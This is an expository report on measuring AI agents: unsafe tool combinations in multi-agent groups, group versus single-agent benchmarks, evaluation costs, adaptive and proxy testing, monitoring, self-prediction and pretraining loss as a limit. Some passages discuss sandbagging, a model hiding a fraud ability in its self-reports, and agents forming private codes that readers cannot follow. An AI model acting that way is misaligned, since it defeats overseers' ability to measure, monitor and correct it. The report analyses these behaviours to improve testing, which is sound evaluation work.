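- The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is everything that someone who starts with the set $A$ can get by applying the rules until they add nothing new.
- $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities. A set $A$ is safe if $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ contains nothing from $F$.

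The main theorem is that two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let $u_1$ be reading suppliers' bank details, $u_2$ sending email outside the firm, and $f$ leaking the details, which is forbidden. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \quad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

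An agent that can only read the records is safe, and so is one that can only send email, but together they can leak the details. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single input, because anything the pair could reach would then trace back to one tool that one of them already had.

Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is not new, since security researchers have studied similar combinations of privileges for decades. It isn't always harmful either. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), describes a telecoms company whose billing agent and service agent can provide a service to a customer only by working together. A firm that banned every such combination would lose much of the benefit of having several agents.

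The theorem shows only that nobody can infer the group's safety from separate verdicts of "safe". Despite the paper's title, someone who has the rules and a list of each agent's tools can still predict what the group can do by pooling the lists and calculating the closure.

The calculation takes little compute. A program counts the inputs each rule still lacks, lowers the count as they become available, and applies the rule when the count reaches zero. For $n$ capabilities and $m$ rules with at most $k$ inputs each, the number of steps grows in proportion to $n + mk$. The firm may need only one check to cover the more than one billion teams that thirty agents could form. Taking tools away from a safe set never makes it unsafe, so if all thirty agents are safe together, every smaller team is safe too.

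If the items are not safe together, the firm may want a list of the minimal unsafe sets, which are the unsafe combinations that become safe when any one item is removed. That list can be far too long to use. Suppose a forbidden goal requires twenty things, and each has its own two tools, either of which can supply it. There are then more than a million minimal unsafe sets.

Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public collections and found that 42.6 per cent had at least one step that depended on several inputs at once. The figure relies on an automatic labelling rule, and checks on two further collections were still pending. It suggests that joint dependencies are common in this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous.

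The model leaves out much of what earlier measures provide. It treats a capability as either present or absent, so it cannot represent a persuasion level of 45 or a 3 per cent chance of success. It also assumes that capabilities never run out. Pooling the tools assumes that the agents share everything, so the check reports a possible leak even if the firm has blocked all messages between the agent that reads and the agent that sends.

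A more serious limitation is that someone has to write the rules. If nobody realised that a comment field in a supplier's web portal could carry information out of the firm, the calculation will miss that route. A result of "safe" therefore means only that no known combination reaches a forbidden goal.

### Groups against single agents

The hypergraph also can't show how well a group will perform. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of single agents with that of four kinds of group. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without checking them. Centralised groups had a coordinator, decentralised groups debated, and hybrid groups combined coordination with debate. The study covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks and 260 combinations in all. Single agents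 and groups had the same prompts, tools and total computing budgets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of group | Relative change, worst to best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
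| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3 per cent, but this average hides important differences between tasks. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. To craft an object in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three turns. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Their messages used up tokens that the agents needed for planning.

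Kim and colleagues then tried to predict success from the models' general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and measurements of how the agents coordinated. On combinations not used to fit it, their formula explained 37 per cent of the variation in success. A much simpler formula using only general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 per cent. The coordination measurements, which are the part about composition, therefore added very little.

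The full formula picked the best design for 87 per cent of held-out combinations, but those came from benchmarks used to fit it. It was much less accurate at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar benchmark. A firm could use such a formula to choose between designs for a familiar job, but it would still have to test the group of agents on a new job.

Kim and colleagues also report that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The pattern held in 15 of 16 later comparisons. But the office tasks are an exception, and the statistical term that tests the pattern directly is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the small number of benchmarks (six).

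They also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times. This figure estimates the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. The groups failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents failed 53 per cent, so the groups failed only about 1.2 times as often.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with five kinds of group on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave each system the same maximum number of tokens for reasoning. These are the average success rates over four models and two sets of questions:

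| Token budget | Single agent | Agents working in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

On average, the single agent matched or beat the groups except at the smallest budget, which left too little room for useful reasoning. Some groups also used more of their budget. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents working in sequence wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but were less accurate. If a comparison ignores how much computation each system uses, gains from extra tokens can be mistaken for gains from teamwork.

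Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ a message that another agent writes from $C$. Then

$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a supplier's file can't contain more information about the right payment than the file does. An ideal reader of the whole file would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

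The inequality assumes an ideal reader, and real models fall short of that. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the words in the context with random ones, the agents working in sequence did better than the single agent, perhaps because separate steps helped filter out the noise. The inequality also assumes that the group knows nothing the single agent doesn't, so it doesn't apply when agents have access to different records. The experiment used only text questions without tools, so it is weak evidence about an agent that processes payments.

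### Whether restricted agents are safer in a group

Neither comparison measured harm, so both bear only indirectly on Hyland and colleagues' claim that a group of restricted agents is safer than one general agent. That claim rests on how the group is structured. Engineers can check a narrow agent against a short contract, log what it sends to the others, and trace a failure to one agent or one message. Agents can also check one another's work. If two agents each miss 10 per cent of fraudulent invoices, together they will miss only 1 per cent if their errors are independent, but still 10 per cent if both run on the same model and miss the same invoices.

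One objection is that groups can behave in ways nobody could foresee from their members. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Riedl in which ten agents each proposed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Giving them different personas led them to settle into different roles, and telling them to think about the other agents changed how they coordinated. Performance improved only when the agents both differed and coordinated, which tests of each agent alone would hardly have predicted.

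Hyland and colleagues reply that people can read the messages between agents far more easily than the internal activity of a large model. A group may be harder to explain in detail but easier to govern. This is a reasonable answer as long as the messages stay readable and someone has time to read them. Hyland and colleagues themselves ask how to stop agents from developing private codes when they have few tokens for communication. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, also warns of such codes, and of "collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses".

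The other main objection is that if the coordinator needs all the information and control over all the tools to direct the other agents, the firm has rebuilt the general agent it wanted to avoid. The hypergraph shows how easily this can happen. Even a coordinator with no tools of its own can cause the leak if it can ask one agent to read bank details and another to send an email containing them.

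Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow mandates, having several coordinators check one another, and referring critical decisions to people. In the invoice system, the coordinator could receive only an invoice number and a verdict of "match" or "mismatch". It would then have no bank details to pass on, but it also couldn't notice an odd supplier address. So by the data processing inequality, the firm gives up some potential accuracy for this protection.

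Some evidence suggests that a coordinator doesn't have to be the most capable agent in the group. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that centralised groups with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than those with weak workers and a strong coordinator, for all three companies' models. For OpenAI's and Google's models, however, centralised groups that mixed strong and weak agents did worse than those with only strong agents. A weak coordinator with broad permissions could still be dangerous, so limiting what it can see and request matters more than choosing a weaker model.

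These safeguards apply only to groups that one organisation controls. People can combine models from different developers for harmful purposes, even if each model is safe on its own.

The case for restricted groups is strongest when software outside the agents enforces the barriers between them, for example when the payment tool rejects any account number that isn't in the firm's records. The case is much weaker when safety depends on each agent being unable to do the whole job alone, because the others may supply what it lacks. A fair test would give a restricted group and a single agent equally strict permissions, match them on cost and on success with legitimate invoices, and count how many frauds get past each.

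## Measuring cheaply, monitoring in use, and the agent's knowledge of its own limits

That comparison would be expensive. Suppose 2 per cent of frauds get past the single agent and 1 per cent get past the group. The firm would have to send about 2,300 fraudulent messages to each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). At that rate of $1.84 a run, the firm's 4,600 runs would cost about $8,500, and the results would apply only until somebody changed the agents.

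Hyland and colleagues ask for efficient measurability, which covers both estimates before deployment and monitoring in use. A measure can meet one requirement without the other. A firm may be able to afford one persuasion test with human volunteers before deployment, but not one every week. It can easily count the emails an agent sends each day, but only after the agent has started work. How much testing is worth paying for also depends on the decision. A developer about to release a model to millions of people can justify spending $8,500 far more easily than a firm whose agent saves it $500 a month.

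### What makes agent tests expensive

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, while an ordinary benchmark question needs only one answer. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the median cost of a run through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified was $163. A single task cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and the software around it. Longer tasks can cost more. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long research and engineering tasks in mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $89.90 per task, and GPT-5.5 scored almost as well for $16.50.

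An agent may fail a task today that it completed yesterday, so testers need to repeat runs, which multiplies these costs. The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for only one run of each agent on each benchmark. Testers also need somewhere for the agent to act, such as a copy of the firm's payment system with invented suppliers. *Video2World* (2026) tested nine coding agents on 222 tasks. Running the models cost about $9,700 and took 1,044 hours, and running and marking what the agents built took another 286 hours on a graphics processor.

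Comparing agents with people adds wages to the cost of measurement. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used for its original time horizon measure took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build longer ones as models improve. Timing people on longer tasks takes more paid hours.

### Choosing the next task

Much of this money is spent on tasks that provide little information. For example, testers learn almost nothing when a strong agent succeeds on a very easy invoice. Adaptive testing avoids such tasks by using the results so far to choose the next one. It relies on item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index. If the slope is 1, an agent of ability $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $b$ with probability $p = \sigma(\theta - b)$.

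Testers gain $p(1-p)$ of information about $\theta$ from each task. The information is highest, at 0.25, when the task's difficulty equals the agent's ability and the agent has an even chance of success. When the difficulty is three units above the ability, $p$ is 0.047 and the information is 0.045, so testers would need five or six such tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task.

Suppose the testers' initial estimate of the invoice agent's ability is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. They choose an invoice of difficulty 0, perhaps a slightly blurred scan, and the agent matches it correctly. The new estimate is the value of $\theta$ that best fits both the initial bell curve and the success. To find it, they maximise $-\theta^2/2 + \log \sigma(\theta)$, which gives

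$$\theta = 1 - \sigma(\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta \approx 0.40.$$

The standard deviation falls to about 0.90. The next invoice should have a difficulty close to 0.40, and if the agent fails on it, the estimate drops to about 0.07. The testers continue until the standard deviation is below a level they set in advance. A good initial estimate shortens the process. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) calculates a new agent's initial estimate by adding an estimate for its model to one for the software around it, both based on other agents' results.

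Reported reductions in the number of questions or tasks vary widely. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) cites earlier work that tested language models with up to 90 per cent fewer questions. *SecProbe* (2026), which generates security tasks for coding agents, reached its target precision after 244 adaptive tasks, about a quarter fewer than the 328 it needed with random ones.

An agent's raw score on an adaptive test is misleading, because an agent that can match 95 per cent of the firm's invoices may pass only about half of those the method selects. Testers have to calculate the agent's score on the full test from its estimated ability, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) does. They also need earlier agents' results to know how difficult each task is, and *Knowing When to Stop* warns that such data may not exist for new or safety-critical tests.

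The method also creates a safety problem because it skips easy tasks. If an agent handles difficult invoices but falls for a crude fraudulent email once in 500 times, an adaptive test would leave out the email because it is too easy. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) reviews other adaptive methods that direct more tests towards rare failures, and these would suit the firm better.

Ndzomga proposes a simpler rule, which keeps only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents passed. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks. Short tests of this kind preserved rankings well. Even when the agents ran on unfamiliar software, the best selection methods put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order, but the share of variation in actual scores that they could predict fell from 90 per cent to 65. A firm can therefore use a short test to choose between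 two vendors, but not to check whether an agent makes fewer than two errors in 100. The rule also drops the hardest tasks, which add mostly noise to a ranking but which a regulator needs to estimate an upper limit on capability.

### Predicting agent results from ordinary questions

A proxy test replaces the agent tasks altogether. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, predicted how 14 models would score on four agent benchmarks from questions that need only a single answer. The questions came from 19 benchmarks that test skills such as planning, following instructions and interpreting images. For each agent benchmark, they selected 100 questions, favouring those on which the models' results tracked their agent scores, and fitted a formula that converts a model's answers into a predicted score. To test the method, they left out one model at a time, repeated the selection and fitting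 with the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score.

| Agent benchmark | Work | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Web research | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Software repair with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing software tests | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

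The proxy cost less than 1 per cent as much as the full tests. At the paper's prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost about $595, while questions from most of the ordinary benchmarks cost less than two cents each.

On SWE-bench Verified, the proxy's rank correlation of 0.67 is a better guide to how well it works than its error of 2.1 points. A standard regression method that Song and colleagues tried for comparison had an average error of only 2.8 points, even though it could barely rank the models (correlation 0.15). The models' scores must have been close together, so even a poor method could have a low error.

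PACE's choice of questions is also odd. SWE-bench Verified requires agents to repair code from written descriptions, but 63 of the 100 questions PACE uses to predict scores on it involve visual puzzles or images of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the best models most sharply, because most of the models can already handle direct coding questions. The proxy therefore predicts coding scores but has little construct validity. If a developer improved only a model's vision, PACE would probably predict a higher coding score.

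Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from the 14 in its architecture or training. In a related experiment, *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) took several methods for shortening benchmarks, fitted them to weaker models, and then applied them to the strongest 30 per cent. All but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that predictions were more accurate when the data included models released at about the same time as the new one. A proxy is therefore least reliable for a model stronger than all its predecessors, which is the kind of model a company considering a pause most needs to measure.

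Proxies would be more useful as a filter for deciding when to run the full test. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, listed how to use cheap tests this way as an open problem. PACE's average error of 3.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.8 if the errors follow a bell curve. A tester could therefore run the full test whenever a prediction comes within ten points of a limit, or about two standard deviations, and whenever a model is stronger than those used to fit the proxy or is a different kind of model.

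### What to track once the agent is at work

Real invoices provide a steady supply of test cases, but a clerk still has to check the results. If the clerk catches only obvious mistakes, the recorded success rate will be too high, so the clerk should also check a random sample thoroughly.

A change in the mix of tasks can make the overall rate misleading too. The agent in the earlier example gets 95 per cent of typed invoices right and 50 per cent of handwritten ones. With 20 per cent handwritten, its success rate is 86 per cent. If new suppliers raise that share to 40 per cent, the rate falls to 77 per cent, even though the agent hasn't changed. A shift towards typed invoices could hide a real decline. The firm can avoid both mistakes by recording the success rate for each type of invoice separately.

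Tokens, running time and tool calls are cheaper to track because nobody has to judge whether the work was correct. If the agent starts using twice as many tokens per invoice on the same mix of work, the vendor may have changed the model, or the agent may be getting stuck. If the payment tool rejects more account numbers than usual, someone may be attempting fraud. The firm could also have another model grade every step, but the cost grows with the number of steps. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) repeats an estimate that evaluation can account for 10 to 15 per cent of an organisation's spending on deployed language models.

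None of these figures gives reliable warning of rare harms. Suppose the rate of payments to false accounts rises from one in 10,000 invoices to one in 1,000. A firm that handles 1,000 invoices a month would still have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no such payment in the first month.

Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. It classed 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about validity over time, although an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software and surrounding work change.

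### When to test again

Suppose the payment tool accepts only account numbers in the firm's records, which the agent can read but not edit. Testers send 300 fraudulent emails, and the agent never prepares a payment to a false account. The firm then adds a tool that lets the agent update suppliers' addresses and other details. The agent's success rate on everyday tasks may rise, because the records are now more accurate. But the agent can now write a fraudster's account number into the records and prepare a payment to it. The earlier upper limit of 1 per cent no longer applies, because testers sent the 300 emails to an agent that couldn't do this.

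The firm would see nothing wrong in the success rate until the first fraud, so it should retest when something relevant changes instead of waiting for the figures to get worse.

| Change | What may be out of date | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | Limits on harmful actions | Which actions the combined tools allow, then the fraud tests |
| New model | Nearly every result | The full set of tests |
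| Longer memory or larger computing budget | Results on long tasks and upper limits | The longest tasks and the fraud tests |
| New type of invoice | The overall success rate | A sample of the new type |
| Newly published attack or prompting method | Upper limits | The fraud tests, using the new method |

A proxy like PACE would not measure any effect of the new tool. Song and colleagues ran every model with the same agent software, and the 100 questions test the model without any of the firm's tools.

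Shortened tests also need rules for when to check them against the full benchmark. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation between the two versions falls below 0.75. A sudden jump in the success rate on the selected tasks is also a reason for a full run. The 0.75 threshold is a rule of thumb, and a firm with more at stake could reasonably set it higher.

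### Whether models can predict their own failures

The firm would need less monitoring if the agent recognised the invoices it was likely to get wrong. Hyland and colleagues include this ability on their list as metacognitive awareness, and they allow the knowledge to be local, shared or distributed. The invoice agent might recognise that it can't read a scan, several agents might consult a common list of weaknesses, or the agent that sorts the post might know to send handwritten invoices to a clerk.

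An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), trained models to predict which questions they could answer. They did well overall, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

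In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each model could solve about half of the tasks. If it accepted a contract, it gained $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. A model that knew which tasks it could solve would have earned 50 cents per contract on average, while one that accepted every contract would have earned nothing. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came mainly from overconfidence.

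The third experiment is closest to the work of an agent. Ten models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as models learned more about each task. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they eventually failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length did no better than the others.

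*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) also found that models were poor at predicting whether they would refuse a request or which questions they would find difficult. When asked for questions they could not answer, nearly all the models produced factual questions whose answers they clearly knew. Newer models than those tested may do better, but the mixed results suggest that self-prediction doesn't automatically improve with general ability.

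### A requirement on the agent

Metacognitive awareness is a requirement for the agent, not for the measure, but testers can still measure it. Self-prediction is a capability, so it can have its own axis in a capability profile. Barkan and colleagues scored it by comparing forecasts with outcomes. A high score isn't always reassuring because, as they point out, a hacking agent that can foresee which actions will fail is less likely to be detected.

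A test report should still state whether the agent was allowed to decline tasks. Given 80 typed and 20 handwritten invoices, the agent gets 86 right if it attempts them all. If it hands the handwritten ones to a clerk, it gets 76 of the remaining 80 right, or 95 per cent. The report should therefore give both the share of tasks the agent attempted and its success rate on them.

Consistent overconfidence is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Suppose each correct match saves the firm €5 and each mistake costs it €95, so automatic matching pays only when the chance of success is above 95 per cent. If the agent reports 97 per cent confidence on invoices it matches correctly 80 per cent of the time, the firm loses an average of €15 on each. Once the firm sees this pattern in its records, it can treat a reported 97 per cent as 80 per cent and send those invoices to the clerk. But if the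 agent reports 97 per cent for every invoice, correcting the figure won't show the firm which ones need checking. The firm would also have to repeat the correction whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Self-reports in a safety decision

A firm can safely act on an agent's report that it can't read an invoice, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a clerk's time. But the firm should still run the fraud test if the agent reports that it couldn't carry out a fraud. A model that was hiding the ability would give the same answer, and the results on refusals suggest that even an honest model may predict its own behaviour badly. Barkan and colleagues found that models' stated confidence strongly predicted their decisions, which is some evidence that the reports are sincere. However, the models in that experiment had no obvious reason to hide what they could do.

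Overconfidence may help testers catch sandbagging, which is when a model underperforms on purpose. Suppose a model can solve 60 per cent of the questions on a test but predicts that it will solve 90 per cent, and it aims to score 30 per cent. It would try a third of the questions and deliberately fail the rest, but it would score only 20 per cent. A model that predicted its own success accurately would hit its target. Barkan and colleagues think that such undershooting would be large, and probably detectable, in the models they tested.

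## Using a measure as a limit: the dispute over pretraining loss

A company that has to stop when its models reach a certain score can have the same motive as a sandbagging model to keep scores low. Low scores are easier to fake than the high scores developers usually want, because the model only has to fail. Faking a high score takes some work, such as collecting the answers to a benchmark.

Two requirements matter much more once a measure is used as a limit. The first is comparability. A value should mean the same thing at every company the limit binds, so if two companies measured the same model, their results should agree or convert by a known rule. The second is resistance to gaming. The measure should still track capability after developers have a reason to optimise it.

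Developers can game a measure by manipulation or by substitution. Manipulation changes the score without changing what the model can do. Substitution adds ability in a way the measure doesn't capture, so the score is accurate but goes with more ability than it used to. Suppose the firm rejects any invoice agent that scores above 50 on persuasion. A vendor could manipulate the score by making its agent write dull letters during the test. Or it could use substitution and make the agent better at forging documents, which the test doesn't cover. Inspectors might catch the manipulation by examining the test, but they wouldn't find the substitution that way because the test result is accurate.

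### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The tester shows a model the start of a text and looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The tester repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

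Suppose a model predicts the text "Payment due within 30 days" and gives the four tokens after "Payment" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. Its loss is 0.83, and its perplexity is $e^{0.83}$, or about 2.3. On average, its predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "30" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2 would have a loss of 0.66.

To measure pretraining loss, the tester needs only the probabilities the model assigns to a text, so there are no answers to grade or prompts to refine. The loss still depends on the choice of text and on how the software divides it into tokens.

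### Pachocki's case for perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques AI companies use to turn a raw model into a product mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a program to compress a very large body of text. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a token that a model predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. To predict the total at the foot of an invoice, a model has to add up the lines, so a lower loss on invoices is some evidence that it can do arithmetic. Pachocki therefore regards progress in compression as the key to understanding progress in AI, and he wants developers to use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

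OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the company has tested models on code from its private codebase, which it keeps out of training. This guards against the problem that undermined SWE-bench Verified, where models had already seen some of the answers.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values that Pachocki published. The middle two columns follow from the losses, if OpenAI averages them over tokens as Raschka describes.

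| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects |

A rise from 40 to 47 per cent looks far too small to separate GPT-4 from a model that solves open problems. One reason may be that the average counts every token equally, including brackets and indentation. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and ten of them carry the decisive ideas. A model that raises its probability on those ten from 1 to 50 per cent lowers its average loss by only 0.039. Another model could achieve the same reduction by multiplying its probability on the 990 routine tokens by 1.04, while still giving the decisive tokens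 a probability of 1 per cent.

So the loss can fall predictably without anyone knowing which abilities will come with each fall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted where on the scale particular capabilities would appear. This is a weakness of using loss as a limit, because whoever sets the limit at 0.70 has to guess what a model at that loss will be able to do.

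Pachocki's limits would each be tied to a milestone in monitoring and be based on what Kaplan calls "loss and other measurements". Altman and Brockman would allow looser limits as safety methods improve. Constantin points out that they have not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Pachocki also concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, can greatly improve answers without reducing the model's perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Publishing the figures also gives rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this drawback.

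### The sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI published losses for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR, leaving out an unreleased internal model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. METR now puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

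The change matters a great deal to anyone setting a limit, because going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but less than six months at the new one. A company that had agreed in 2025 to improve its monitoring before reaching 0.69 would have thought it had plenty of time.

The break could be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry, partly because recent models train more on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but a change in 2024 can't by itself explain a break in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but accepts that it could be.

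The forum user gw (2026) offers a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then did a few larger training runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is definitely true. If it is right, some of the fall was OpenAI catching up, and the rate should slow.

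Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was relatively flat. Data from only two companies can't rule out that progress also sped up across the field. AI now does a growing share of AI research, which could lower the loss at both companies.

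Oddly, the Epoch index and METR's own capability index show no break at the same point. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest that performance depends both on how well the raw model predicts text and on how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens to work through a problem. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores with little change in the loss. OpenAI's balance between the two has shifted over time, so a fast fall in loss may have coincided with slower progress in using tokens. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

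The opposite mismatch occurred two years earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best index scores began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in that period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, though they were released almost three years apart. Anyone tracking only the loss would have concluded that OpenAI was barely making progress.

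### What Kaplan accepts

Kaplan calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution because companies rarely share such data, and he published Anthropic's curve in return. He also describes loss as an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pretraining loss has an unusual advantage as a limit because developers can estimate it before they train a model. They think that the final loss of a well-trained model follows a power law in the compute used to train it, so they can extrapolate from small models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting GPT-4's loss on the company's internal code, and says that OpenAI could predict some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. A company could therefore learn that a planned model would probably cross a limit before paying for most of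 its training, whereas it can't run an agent benchmark on the model until the model exists.

Loss has also remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Unlike a benchmark, loss is hard to saturate, because a model can nearly always get a little better at predicting unfamiliar text.

### Equal losses and unequal models

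Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards outputs for scoring well. To show how much that can be, he compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page on the method, explains that Anthropic adapted the Epoch index, using internal as well as public benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures:

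| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) uses a trend of 29 points a year, taken from METR's graph of the index. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about nine months of recent progress, none of which would count toward a limit on loss.

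Despite these comparisons, loss seems to work reasonably well as a measure of the raw model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, without the long reasoning of o1 and o3. Loss seems less reliable as a measure of the finished agent, which is what the invoice firm buys.

### Manipulating the number and getting round the limit

Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its loss by how it organises training and formats the evaluation. For example, it could move much of its code from pretraining to a later training stage. The raw model would then predict code badly when measured, but the finished model would still be good at programming.

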